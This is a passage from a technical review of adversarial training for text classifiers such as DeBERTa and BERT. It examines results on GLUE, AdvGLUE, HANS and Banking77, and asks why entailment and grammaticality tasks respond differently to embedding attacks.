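An unlucky seed could explain the MRPC result, because Altinisik and colleagues give one score per method and do not say how many runs it represents. DeBERTa can be difficult to fine-tune. Yuan and colleagues got "corrupted and sub-optimal" results from it with their usual settings, and they doubled the number of epochs to six. But Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in BERT-base, which is closer in size to the DeBERTa model here. The timing would also be unusual for a bad seed, because in the failed BERT runs the model never learned the task, whereas DeBERTa had already had three epochs of ordinary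 fine-tuning on MRPC before PGD training began.

PGD training may instead push the model towards a constant answer. A classifier that always gives "equivalent" a probability of 0.68 has an average loss of about 0.63, and no attack can raise that loss. But if an attack cuts a sensitive model's probability for the right label to 0.1, the loss on that example is 2.3. After ordinary fine-tuning, DeBERTa got only 12% of attacked MRPC examples right, so ignoring the input would have been a quick way to reduce the training loss. A3T makes misclassified examples easier, which may have helped the model avoid giving a constant answer.

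An experiment by Cohen, Simai and Shaham in *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) supports this explanation. They trained BERT-base on 1,000 examples from Banking77, a dataset outside GLUE of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories. They used a one-step attack on the embeddings and updated only a small set of added weights. Clean accuracy was 66.4% when the model was trained without the attack and 72.9% with a radius of 0.0001 under the maximum norm. It fell to 63.0% at 0.001 and 4.4% at 0.01, the radius that Altinisik and colleagues used. These are averages over five seeds, so one unlucky run cannot explain the collapse. But BERT's embeddings and training set-up differ from DeBERTa's, and the same radius did not make DeBERTa's accuracy collapse on RTE. Several runs on MRPC at two or three radii would show whether the seed or the radius was responsible.

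### Does adversarial training help when data are scarce?

Adversarial training with a small enough radius often improves clean accuracy, especially on small datasets. Pereira and colleagues compared four ways of fine-tuning BERT-base, using a radius of 0.00001 for virtual and targeted adversarial training. The table gives development scores. The last two columns show the gain from targeted training over ordinary fine-tuning on the development set and on GLUE's hidden test set.

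| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | FreeLB | Virtual | Targeted | Gain, development | Gain, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,490 | 63.5 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 72.6 | +9.1 | +3.3 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 3,668 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 88.2 | +4.1 | +3.4 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 54.7 | 59.1 | 58.2 | 58.5 | +3.8 | +7.7 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.6 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 91.1 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.2 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
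| QQP (accuracy) | 363,846 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 91.8 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| MNLI, matched | 392,702 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 86.2 | +1.7 | +1.2 |

The three smallest tasks gain the most on both sets. Pereira and colleagues single out RTE, MRPC and STS-B based on a different comparison, in which BERT-base with targeted training beat BERT-large with ordinary fine-tuning. Targeted training raised STS-B's development correlations by only about one point over BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning.

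The choice of target label explains little of the improvement on RTE and MRPC. Both tasks have two labels, so each example has only one wrong label to target. Virtual adversarial training achieves most of the improvement and falls short by about four development examples on RTE and two on MRPC.

The 9.1-point gain on RTE also overstates the benefit. The test gain is barely a third as large, although the ordinary test scores come from the public leaderboard rather than a matched run. Jiang and colleagues reported the same ordinary development score, 63.5, in their work on SMART, and SMART's limit on updates raised it to 70.8 without any attack. A low starting score leaves room for almost any stabilising method to help. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the optimiser and retested several such methods on BERT-large, most of the benefits shrank, and some methods did no better than longer training.

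Random noise can produce large gains too. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 1,000 RTE examples, and adding noise between the layers raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 78.6%. They also switched off dropout for the noisy runs, so some of the gain may have come from that change. Still, a 17-point gain without adversarial perturbations shows that improvement on a small dataset is weak evidence that adversarial training in particular helps.

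### Why did LoRA gain so much more than full fine-tuning?

Cohen and colleagues report an even larger gain for DeBERTa-v3. On a small subset of Banking77, adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 23.6 points with LoRA but only 1.3 points with full fine-tuning.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

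$$W = W_0 + AB$$

If *W*₀ is a *d* × *k* matrix, *A* is *d* × *r* and *B* is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is small. Cohen and colleagues used a rank of 4 for DeBERTa. For a 768 × 768 matrix, LoRA then trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824, about 1% as many.

They suggest that this restriction makes the adversarial signal "more focused and effective", whereas full fine-tuning has enough free parameters to overfit the attacked examples. The gains with two other restricted methods are consistent with this, at 16.0 points for BitFit (which trains only the bias terms) and 13.3 for adapters (small trainable modules inside each layer).

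A simpler explanation is that the LoRA baseline had not finished learning. The 23.6 points are a difference, and Cohen and colleagues do not give the accuracies behind it. A model at 50% can gain 23.6 points, but one at 90% cannot. Their BERT-base results do include the accuracies, and the gain from adversarial training is largest where LoRA alone does badly:

| Share of Banking77 training data | LoRA | LoRA with adversarial training | Gain |
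|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.6 | 91.8 | +0.2 |
| 50% | 89.1 | 89.9 | +0.9 |
| 20% | 82.5 | 84.8 | +2.3 |
| 10% | 66.4 | 72.9 | +6.4 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 43.3 | +7.0 |

With 5% of the data, ordinary adapter training reached 58.7%, so the examples contained much more information than LoRA had extracted. DeBERTa-v3's results on BLESS, where the model classifies the relation between two words, provide a similar hint. With 1,000 training examples, ordinary LoRA already scored 89.81%, and adversarial training scored 89.83%.

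Given the training settings, the baseline may not have finished training. Cohen and colleagues list a single learning rate, 0.0001, and do not report tuning it separately for each method. Recent comparisons of LoRA variants show that this can mislead. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA by 11 points on mathematics problems at a very low learning rate, where plain LoRA's updates were too small. When the learning rate was tuned, plain LoRA reached a higher best score than most of the variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), which retested ten LoRA methods, also concludes that poorly chosen learning rates create a false impression of progress.

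Neither comparison included adversarial training, so they show only that the problem is common. Cohen and colleagues gave both versions the same number of epochs, which rules out extra training time as the cause, but the baseline may still have needed more epochs. With 1,000 MNLI examples, Zhang and colleagues raised BERT-large from 52.2% to 67.5% just by training longer. A fair test for DeBERTa-v3 would first require tuning the learning rate and number of epochs for ordinary LoRA. If the 23.6-point gain then disappeared, adversarial training would have sped up learning without improving the finished model.

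### Starting from a model trained on MNLI

A more dependable way to improve RTE is to fine-tune the model on a larger task, MNLI, before fine-tuning it on the small dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested this on BERT-large with the corrected optimiser and 20 seeds. RTE accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.8%, and MRPC's F1 score rose from 90.8 to 91.8. RTE benefits more because it is nearly the same task as MNLI. MRPC, which involves judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, is related to MNLI but less similar.

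Yuan and colleagues also started from a model already trained on MNLI, in their case DeBERTa-base. It averaged 84.8% on RTE over three seeds, 11.5 points more than Altinisik and colleagues' ordinary model and 7.6 more than A3T. They also searched over four learning rates, so the MNLI start may not account for the whole difference, but the 11.5 points are similar to the 12.3 in Zhang and colleagues' controlled test. Adding noise between the layers then raised RTE accuracy by only 0.6 points. A3T might also improve accuracy less if it started from this stronger model.

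Higher clean accuracy does not guarantee better resistance to attack. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, tested ten models on detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They fine-tuned each model on 600 examples of one task, either directly or after training on 12,000 examples of another. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with two methods that replace words with synonyms.

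After the extra training, clean accuracy rose in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and task. But the attack success rate, the share of correct answers that an attack overturns, rose in 25, and accuracy under attack fell in 22. RoBERTa-base, the closest of these models to DeBERTa-base, kept an average clean accuracy of 76%, while its accuracy under attack dropped from 44% to 39%. Larger models in the same family tended to be less affected.

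This result may not carry over to RTE, because the gains in clean accuracy were much smaller than those from fine-tuning on MNLI first. Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. If fine-tuning on MNLI first raised clean accuracy on RTE from 73% to 85% and the attack success rate from 50% to 55%, accuracy under attack would still rise, from 36.5% to about 38%. Turbal and colleagues did not test DeBERTa or any GLUE task, and no published work seems to measure how fine-tuning on MNLI first changes DeBERTa's accuracy under attack on RTE or MRPC.

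Including attacked examples in the training data may offset some of the harm. Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on the three bias tasks in turn, with and without attacked text as 10% of the data. On the last task, gender bias, including attacked text lowered one attack's success rate from 33% to 26% and raised accuracy under that attack from 47% to 50%. It also lowered clean accuracy by two points.

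## Why do entailment and grammaticality tasks behave differently?

After ordinary fine-tuning, DeBERTa-base loses almost all its correct answers on the entailment tasks RTE and MNLI under an embedding attack, but keeps half of them on QQP. A shortage of training data can't explain both entailment results, because MNLI is the largest GLUE task. A likely reason is that a single word can change whether one sentence follows from another, so a model that judges entailment well has to react to small differences. Grammaticality, which CoLA tests, also depends on small differences.

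### Type of task and amount of data

The table gives the scores that Altinisik and colleagues measured before any adversarial training. The last column is attacked accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Task | What the model judges | Training examples | Clean | Under embedding attack | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Entailment, two labels | 2,490 | 73.3 | 1.2 | 2% |
| MNLI | Entailment, three labels | 392,702 | 86.1 | 4.7 | 5% |
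| MRPC | Paraphrase | 3,668 | 88.7 | 12.0 | 14% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 67,349 | 93.0 | 23.1 | 25% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 104,743 | 92.1 | 40.1 | 44% |
| QQP | Paraphrase | 363,846 | 91.4 | 45.8 | 50% |

More training data is associated with much greater robustness on the paraphrase tasks but almost no difference on the entailment tasks. QQP has 99 times as much training data as MRPC, and its attacked accuracy is 33.8 points higher. MNLI has 158 times as much as RTE, but its attacked accuracy is only 3.5 points higher. GLUE counts QNLI as an inference task, but the model mostly has to match a question with its answer. Under attack, the model keeps far more of its correct answers on QNLI than on MNLI, even though QNLI has about a quarter of the training data.

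Dataset size is still consistent with most of the results in the table. The five tasks other than MNLI rank in the same order by number of training examples and by attacked accuracy, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. The case for an effect of task type therefore depends heavily on MNLI. MNLI's third label gives the attack a second wrong answer it can cause, but this can't fully explain MNLI's poor result, since RTE has two labels and does even worse.

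Task difficulty is another possible explanation. The three tasks with the lowest clean accuracy also have the lowest accuracy under attack, in the same order. On a harder task, more examples probably lie close to the model's decision boundary, where a small perturbation is enough to change the answer.

The gap between MRPC and QQP could also come from their labels. Most changes to a pair of sentences make them less alike, so it may be easier for an attack to make a matching pair stop matching than to do the reverse. If DeBERTa got every matching pair wrong and every other pair right, it would score about 63% on QQP and 32% on MRPC, a 31-point gap that is close to the real one. This explanation is a guess, because Altinisik and colleagues do not report accuracy for each label.

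Comparing six tasks that differ in all these ways can't separate the causes. A better test would fine-tune DeBERTa on the same number of examples from each task, with several seeds, and merge two of MNLI's labels so that every task has two labels.

The weakness on MNLI can be at least partly corrected. A3T raised accuracy under attack to 43.7%, about 10 points above the majority-class rate and 10.5 points above PGD training. This was A3T's largest lead over PGD training under attack on any of the six tasks.

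### How one word changes the label

In this example, the premise is "The director shot the whole film in Berlin." The table shows the correct label when the same four words complete a hypothesis and when they complete a line from a film review.

| Last word | "The director shot the whole film in …" | "A wonderful film set in …" |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Entailment | Positive |
| Europe | Entailment | Positive |
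| France | Contradiction | Positive |
| winter | Neutral | Positive |

"Germany" and "France" appear in similar sentences, so language models tend to give them similar vectors. An entailment classifier has to distinguish between them, though a sentiment classifier can ignore the difference. Some word swaps, such as "dreadful" for "wonderful", do change sentiment, but an attack can avoid many of these by excluding antonyms.

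Entailment also has a direction. "The film was shot in Berlin" entails "The film was shot in Germany", but not the reverse. Swapping these two sentences therefore turns an entailment into a neutral pair, whereas two questions that mean the same thing do so in either order.

*NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) uses this structure to build attacks with known labels. Its rules come from natural logic, a way of drawing inferences directly from the wording of sentences. The new hypothesis must follow from the old one to keep an entailment, and the old one must follow from the new one to keep a contradiction. Replacing "Germany" with "Europe" therefore keeps the entailment when the premise mentions Berlin. If the premise instead says that the director shot the whole film in Warsaw, the same replacement turns a contradiction into an entailment.

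Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "The alien threw tennis balls" entails "The alien threw balls", but "The alien did not throw balls" entails "The alien did not throw tennis balls". An attack that picks replacements only by similarity does not account for this.

Neutral pairs are harder to handle by rule. Zheng and Zhu use the same rule for them as for contradictions, and it can fail. For example, the hypothesis "The man is eating" is neutral given the premise "The man is outdoors". The new hypothesis "The man is eating in his kitchen" entails the original hypothesis but contradicts the premise.

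The neutral label also makes it easier for a small edit to change the correct label from entailment, because the hypothesis only has to become slightly more specific than the premise supports. In one of Zheng and Zhu's examples, the premise says that a woman is wearing a nice big hat. When the hypothesis was changed to say that the hat was straw, RoBERTa still answered "entailment", though the premise doesn't establish what the hat is made of. On MNLI, changes from entailment to neutral fooled RoBERTa in 50.7% of cases, compared with 35.1% for changes from contradiction to entailment. These figures count only cases where most annotators agreed with the new label.

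People also find some of these boundaries unclear. Pereira and colleagues grouped MNLI's development examples by how much five annotators agreed on the label. Targeted adversarial training improved BERT's accuracy at every level of agreement, with larger gains on the ambiguous examples.

An embedding attack leaves the true label unchanged, so the link to DeBERTa's scores is indirect. To tell "Germany" from "France", a model must respond strongly to some small differences between vectors, and an attack can push every token's vector in the directions that most affect the answer. This would explain the low scores on MNLI and RTE, but nobody appears to have tested it directly.

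### Attacks on the hypothesis and the premise

Text attacks support the idea that entailment often depends on one word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaced important words with ones that BERT predicts from the context, and compared this with TextFooler, an earlier attack that replaces words with others that have similar vectors. Each attack targeted a fine-tuned BERT and changed either the hypothesis or the premise. SNLI is an older entailment dataset with the same three labels as MNLI.

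| | Clean accuracy | Hypothesis attacked | Premise attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT-ATTACK | 85.1 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| MNLI, TextFooler | 85.1 | 9.6 | 25.3 |
| SNLI, BERT-ATTACK | 89.4 | 7.4 | 16.1 |
| SNLI, TextFooler | 89.4 | 4.0 | 20.8 |

Attacking the hypothesis did more damage than attacking the premise in every comparison, even though MNLI hypotheses average 11 words and premises 21. BERT-ATTACK changed 8.8% of the words in an MNLI hypothesis, which is about one word. On film reviews averaging 215 words, it changed 4.4%, or about nine words, and left accuracy at 11.4%. The entailment model was more fragile when measured by the number of words changed, although Li and colleagues conclude from the low percentage that reviews are easier to attack.

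Short hypotheses also limit the attacker's choices. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), an attack on the hypothesis succeeded 70% of the time, less often than a similar attack on film reviews, and the paper attributes this to the short sentences. The entailment attack also had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, which is harder because the neutral label lies between them. Newer attacks have largely overcome the limited choice of changes in short hypotheses. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which trains its attacker with reinforcement learning, reduces accuracy to around 2% or less on three inference datasets by changing only the hypothesis. A successful attack takes 13 to 16 queries on average.

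BERT-ATTACK succeeds on entailment partly because its substitutions can change the correct label. It filters out antonyms for sentiment tasks but not for entailment, and words that BERT predicts for the same position can have very different meanings. Li and colleagues asked three people to label 100 original and 100 attacked examples from each of two datasets. Human accuracy fell from 90% to 70% on MNLI and from 91% to 85% on film reviews. Li and colleagues attribute the larger drop on MNLI to the many words that its premises and hypotheses share, since changing a shared word obscures the relation between the sentences.

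Models were also often marked wrong on MNLI examples built to attack other models. Their accuracy on these transferred examples was 43% to 60%, compared with 71% to 87% on film reviews. Shared weaknesses could cause this, but so could attacks that changed the correct label, because any good model should then change its answer.

Zheng and Zhu counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model and a majority of at least three annotators gave the intended label. By this measure, BERT-ATTACK succeeded against BERT on 37.4% of MNLI examples, and their own logic-based attack on 39.7%. Li and colleagues did not apply such a check, and their figures for attacks on the hypothesis work out to a success rate of 91%. The two experiments differ in other ways, including which sentences the attack could change, but much of the gap probably comes from examples that would have failed this check.

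Entailment does not look uniquely weak when several text attacks are averaged. Before filtering their examples for AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues ran eight automatic attacks on models based on BERT and RoBERTa. The average success rate was 71.4% on RTE, 65.5% on MNLI, 64.3% on QNLI, 63.5% on SST-2 and 42.3% on QQP. The order of sentiment and entailment depends on the attack:

| | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
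| TextFooler | 95.4 | 61.5 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 39.8 | 65.0 |

QQP is the hardest task to attack on average, as it was for DeBERTa under the embedding attack. But the wide gap between MNLI and QNLI disappears, and on the finished AdvGLUE set DeBERTa-large did best on RTE. The near-zero scores on entailment may therefore be specific to embedding attacks or to that DeBERTa experiment.

### When a model should change its answer

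Training a model to ignore small changes carries a risk if one word can change the right label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) measured two opposite mistakes on MNLI. The model may change its answer when a synonym replaces a word, or keep its answer when an antonym replaces a word and the label should change. The antonym test left out neutral pairs, because an antonym often leaves them neutral.

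Training BERT with SAFER, a method that randomly swaps words for close neighbours throughout training and keeps the original label, cut the synonym attack's success rate from 36.6% to 10.6% but raised the antonym attack's from 57.5% to 63.3%. For RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. In one example, the premise is that employers are still driving. The attacked hypothesis is that an "employee" is still driving, and BERT still answered "entailment" with 99.5% confidence.

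Antonyms don't always change the label, so some of these answers may have been right. The increase is more informative than the level, since the same kind of swap was used before and after training. The side effect can be avoided. Adversarial training with A2T, a less aggressive method, cut the synonym attack's success rate against BERT to 21.7% and left the antonym attack's almost unchanged at 56.5%. Chen and colleagues' own method moves a sentence's representation closer to those of its synonym versions and further from those of its antonym versions. Its better variant lowered the success rate to 25.7% for the synonym attack and 34.3% for the antonym attack, with no loss of clean accuracy.

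Training on perturbed embeddings assumes, as SAFER does, that everything within the radius has the same label. Few if any other words are likely to fall within a radius of 0.01, so the assumption should seldom be false. The model may still become less sensitive to the directions that separate one word from another.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

Entailment models also make mistakes without an attacker. A model can get many MNLI examples right by checking whether the premise contains the words of the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS test to detect three versions of this shortcut. The last two columns show how many MNLI training examples support each shortcut and how many contradict it.

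| Shortcut | The model assumes that a premise entails… | Example where this fails | Support | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

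A model may not learn much even from the contradicting examples. In 133 of the 261 examples for lexical overlap, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could simply learn that this pattern means "contradiction".

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half, so a model that always follows it scores 50%. BERT was nearly perfect on the first half and far below chance on the second. It failed on every pair that swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) found that large language models still relied on word overlap on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning.

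Pereira and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and tested it on HANS without further training. The last column gives estimated accuracy on the half of HANS where the shortcut fails, assuming the model gets the other half entirely right.

| Training method | HANS accuracy | Estimated accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.4 | 11% |
| FreeLB | 62.0 | 24% |
| Virtual adversarial | 62.5 | 25% |
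| Targeted adversarial | 65.8 | 32% |

Adversarial training appears to weaken the shortcut, but even the best model probably still gets about two thirds of the difficult pairs wrong. Its score is similar to those of models trained with methods designed to remove shortcuts. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT averaged 52.4% with ordinary training and 65.0% with the best such method that still recognised entailments reliably.

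HANS scores vary a lot between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs that share their words in a different order ranged from 5% to 55%. These pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so they alone can move the overall score by about 8 points. FreeLB's 6.6-point gain is smaller than that. The 10.4-point gain from targeted training is larger, but Pereira and colleagues give only one HANS score per method, so it could still be partly luck.

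HANS tests whether the model learned a rule that holds for unfamiliar sentences, not whether it resists attack. Its pairs are not altered versions of examples that the model got right, and nobody searches for changes that fool the model. To pass, the model often has to change its answer when two words swap places, whereas resisting attack means keeping the same answer when the meaning has not changed.

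The AdvGLUE example about Severn shows the difference. All 100 BERT models correctly labelled the original MNLI pair as an entailment. But adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis fooled the models that Wang and colleagues attacked, a weakness that HANS scores do not measure.

HANS accuracy can also rise without adversarial training. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) found that fine-tuning BERT-base on MNLI for more than 10 epochs, instead of the usual three, significantly improved HANS accuracy. Pereira and colleagues' targeted training also helped on ordinary but unfamiliar text, raising accuracy on MedNLI, a set of medical sentence pairs, to 60.6% from 43.2% with ordinary training. This fits the view that adversarial training with a very small radius mainly acts as a regulariser.

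### Does robust training help sentiment more?

In *ROAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) compared sentiment and entailment using a single training method. The method adds the loss on embeddings perturbed by a one-step attack to the loss on clean inputs, and penalises differences between the model's clean and perturbed predictions. It also restricts most updates to the parameters that matter most for the task, so the model keeps more of what it learned in pretraining. In the main experiment, they trained RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and MNLI.

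Their headline result is a relative improvement of 18.39% on sentiment and 7.63% on entailment. For each measure, the improvement is the share of the distance to a perfect score that ROAST closes:

$$\Delta = \frac{s - s_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{perfect}} - s_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

The headline figures average this over five measures, and only one of them is accuracy on adversarial text. The others are accuracy on clean text, accuracy on other datasets for the same task, how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and how well it detects unrelated inputs.

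| | Sentiment, ordinary | Sentiment, ROAST | Entailment, ordinary | Entailment, ROAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96.29 | 96.87 | 89.97 | 90.64 |
| Accuracy on other datasets | 91.79 | 92.38 | 64.31 | 63.95 |
| Accuracy on adversarial text | 66.30 | 72.57 | 48.60 | 51.33 |

Accuracy on adversarial text rose by 6.3 points for sentiment and 2.7 points for entailment, which closes 19% and 5% of the gap to 100%. Both adversarial sets include examples that people wrote to fool models, such as the ANLI pairs for entailment, so neither gain measures only resistance to small changes.

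Kim and colleagues suggest that sentiment gains more because SST-2 is easier and has fewer training examples, so models overfit it more readily. SST-2 and MNLI differ in difficulty, training set size and task type, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

The advantage for sentiment also depends on the model. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with six models, measuring each against an ordinary BERT-large. DeBERTa-large gained 12.0 points on sentiment and 8.3 on entailment. BERT-large and ELECTRA-large gained slightly more on entailment than on sentiment, so larger gains on sentiment are at most a tendency.

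### Why grammaticality is a special case

Grammaticality can depend on details that hardly affect meaning. "She gave the museum a painting" is acceptable, but many speakers reject "She donated the museum a painting". Replacing "gave" with "donated" would be a fair attack on a sentiment classifier, but in CoLA it changes the correct label.

Even adding a web link could make a sentence unacceptable. Wang and colleagues restricted distractions to sentiment and entailment tasks partly for this reason, and left CoLA out of AdvGLUE. A fair text attack on CoLA would need replacement words that follow the same grammatical rules as the originals, and people to check the results.

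Embedding attacks avoid this problem, so Altinisik and colleagues could test CoLA. The table gives the Matthews correlations, multiplied by 100:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | PGD training | A3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 61.7 | 37.0 | 37.7 |
| Under embedding attack | −91.4 | −23.0 | −29.0 |

A score of −91.4 means that the attack reverses nearly every answer. If it affects acceptable and unacceptable sentences equally, accuracy is about 4%, close to MNLI's 4.7%. CoLA has more than twice as many training examples as MRPC, which kept 12.0%. This is further evidence that dataset size alone does not explain the results, although CoLA may also be a harder task.

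Adversarial training raised the correlation under attack considerably, but only to −23.0, still below the zero that a model would get by always giving the same answer. The same correlation could result from different error rates. If the model were equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable sentences, −23.0 would correspond to about 38% accuracy. A model that called every unacceptable sentence acceptable and got 85% of the acceptable ones right would have the same correlation but be about 59% accurate. In that case, the improvement would come mostly from a preference for one label.

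The loss on clean CoLA looks more systematic than the collapse on MRPC, because both methods finished within a point of each other on CoLA, while only PGD training collapsed on MRPC. Adversarial training can still help on a grammaticality task, since Pereira and colleagues improved BERT's clean CoLA score with a radius a thousand times smaller. At a radius of 0.01, the training may blur distinctions that CoLA depends on, such as "gave" versus "donated". Measuring clean and adversarial scores at several radii between these two values would show whether any setting protects DeBERTa without this loss.

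## Does adversarial fine-tuning protect against changes to the text itself?

Adversarial fine-tuning on embeddings protects unevenly against changes to the text. On AdvGLUE, SMART raised RoBERTa-large's average score by 3.5 points, but the whole gain came from RTE, and FreeLB barely changed the average. Methods that train on altered text have produced larger gains, including with DeBERTa-v3, though mostly in small or easy tests.

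### How far apart are two tokens?

An embedding attack changes every token's vector slightly. A text attack usually leaves most vectors unchanged but replaces a few with those of other tokens, which can be a much larger change.

If every token's vector has length 1 and two synonyms have a cosine similarity of 0.85, their vectors are 0.55 apart. The table shows how far a vector of 768 numbers can move under three maximum-norm radii used in training.

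| Training | Radius | Furthest a vector can move |
|---|---|---|
| Altinisik and colleagues' PGD training and A3T | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Cohen and colleagues' one-step training | 0.0001 | 0.0028 |
| SMART | 0.00001 | 0.00028 |

The largest radius covers half the distance to the synonym, and SMART's radius covers about a two-thousandth of it. Real vectors vary in length, so these figures only illustrate the scale. The norm also matters, because a Euclidean radius of 0.73 for the whole of "I like this funny movie" allows the same total change as a limit of 0.01 per number, but the attack could apply all of it to one word and reach the synonym.

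Misspellings can be further away still, because they change how the tokenizer splits the text. Cohen and colleagues give the example of "card", which is one token. Without the "a", it becomes two tokens, "c" and "rd", whose vectors have little to do with that of the original word. The extra token also moves later words further from earlier ones. An embedding attack can't add tokens, so it can't reproduce this shift or the effect of adding a web link to the end of a sentence.

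Cohen and colleagues plotted clean and altered sentences in two dimensions. Most sentences with changed words fell inside the region they drew around the clean sentence, while many with changed characters fell outside it. They conclude that training on embeddings should protect against word changes more than character changes. Comparing the two kinds of change is useful, but flattening hundreds of dimensions into two makes points look closer than they are, so the plot does not show that a changed word lies within the training radius.

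Adversarial fine-tuning could still help outside the radius if it made the model less sensitive in the directions in which changes to the text move its input. Tests on altered text are needed to determine whether it does.

### SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT on AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large with three robust training methods (SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT) and tested each resulting model on AdvGLUE. InfoBERT adds penalties from information theory that discourage the model from keeping irrelevant details of the input. The table gives accuracy on the test set, with only the matched part of MNLI. As before, the averages also include the mismatched part and the F1 score on QQP.

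| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | FreeLB | InfoBERT | Majority-class rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.52 | 50.92 | 61.69 | 47.61 | 58.5 |
| QQP | 57.11 | 64.22 | 42.18 | 49.29 | 70.4 |
| MNLI | 50.78 | 45.56 | 31.59 | 50.39 | 37.9 |
| QNLI | 52.48 | 52.17 | 62.29 | 54.86 | 59.3 |
| RTE | 45.39 | 70.39 | 62.17 | 39.47 | 59.5 |
| AdvGLUE average | 50.21 | 53.71 | 50.47 | 46.04 | – |
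| Clean GLUE average | 91.44 | 92.62 | 92.28 | 89.06 | – |

SMART's five-task average rose only because of a 25-point gain on RTE, which added 5.0 points. Over the other four tasks, the average fell from 51.4 to 49.5 with SMART and to 47.6 with FreeLB. FreeLB's gain of nearly 17 points on RTE offset this loss in its five-task average.

The RTE gains are hard to interpret because the ordinary model scored well below the majority-class rate, AdvGLUE's selection of examples puts that model at a disadvantage, and each method has only one reported score. SMART's limit on weight updates also raised BERT's accuracy on clean RTE examples when used without adversarial perturbations, so part of the gain may come from better RTE performance in general.

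SMART lowered BERT-large's AdvGLUE average from 33.68 to 30.29, and accuracy fell on all five tasks, while the clean average hardly changed. These results suggest that gains from adversarial fine-tuning don't come only from making a model less like the ones the attacks targeted. Any change in training does that, and it might raise a model's score, but it didn't raise BERT-large's.

InfoBERT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, even though Wang and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best result. Its average score on clean data was also 2.4 points lower, so this version may have been a weaker classifier overall.

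Breaking the scores down by kind of change gives a clearer picture of what SMART and FreeLB did:

| Kind of example | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements with similar word vectors | 56.54 | 62.93 | 51.95 |
| Replacements that BERT predicts from context | 60.47 | 65.09 | 52.92 |
| Replacements from a dictionary of meanings | 49.81 | 62.65 | 51.15 |
| Misspellings | 57.19 | 58.03 | 53.23 |
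| Combined word changes | 55.92 | 61.37 | 52.18 |
| Changed sentence structure | 50.49 | 55.31 | 50.75 |
| Added distractions | 41.89 | 40.13 | 37.72 |
| Human-written: order of events and negation | 37.78 | 39.27 | 66.87 |
| Human-written: false answers to a question | 35.09 | 31.58 | 64.91 |

SMART helped most with replaced words, hardly at all with misspellings, and not with added distractions. One would expect this order if training on embeddings protects best against nearby changes. However, each word-level average gives RTE the same weight as each of the four other tasks. If SMART's RTE gain was about 25 points for every kind of change, RTE alone would raise each average by 5 points. Only the 12.8-point gain on dictionary replacements is clearly larger than 5 points, and RTE has just 27 examples of that kind.

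FreeLB did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on four of the five kinds of word change, although it was supposed to resist such small changes. Its large gains were on human-written examples, which test whether a model can follow negation or recognise a false answer. Wang and colleagues call both SMART and FreeLB "particularly helpful" for RoBERTa, but for FreeLB they base this on a gain of 0.26 points.

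### CreAT and HyPe

CreAT, whose attack also targets the encoder's output, provides the most direct evidence on DeBERTa. Wu and colleagues used it in a further round of pretraining, in which DeBERTa-large learned to predict hidden words from perturbed embeddings. They then fine-tuned the model for each task in the ordinary way, with no attack. These are the results on the AdvGLUE test set:

| Task | DeBERTa-large | DeBERTa-large with CreAT pretraining | Change |
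|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 57.9 | 63.5 | +5.6 |
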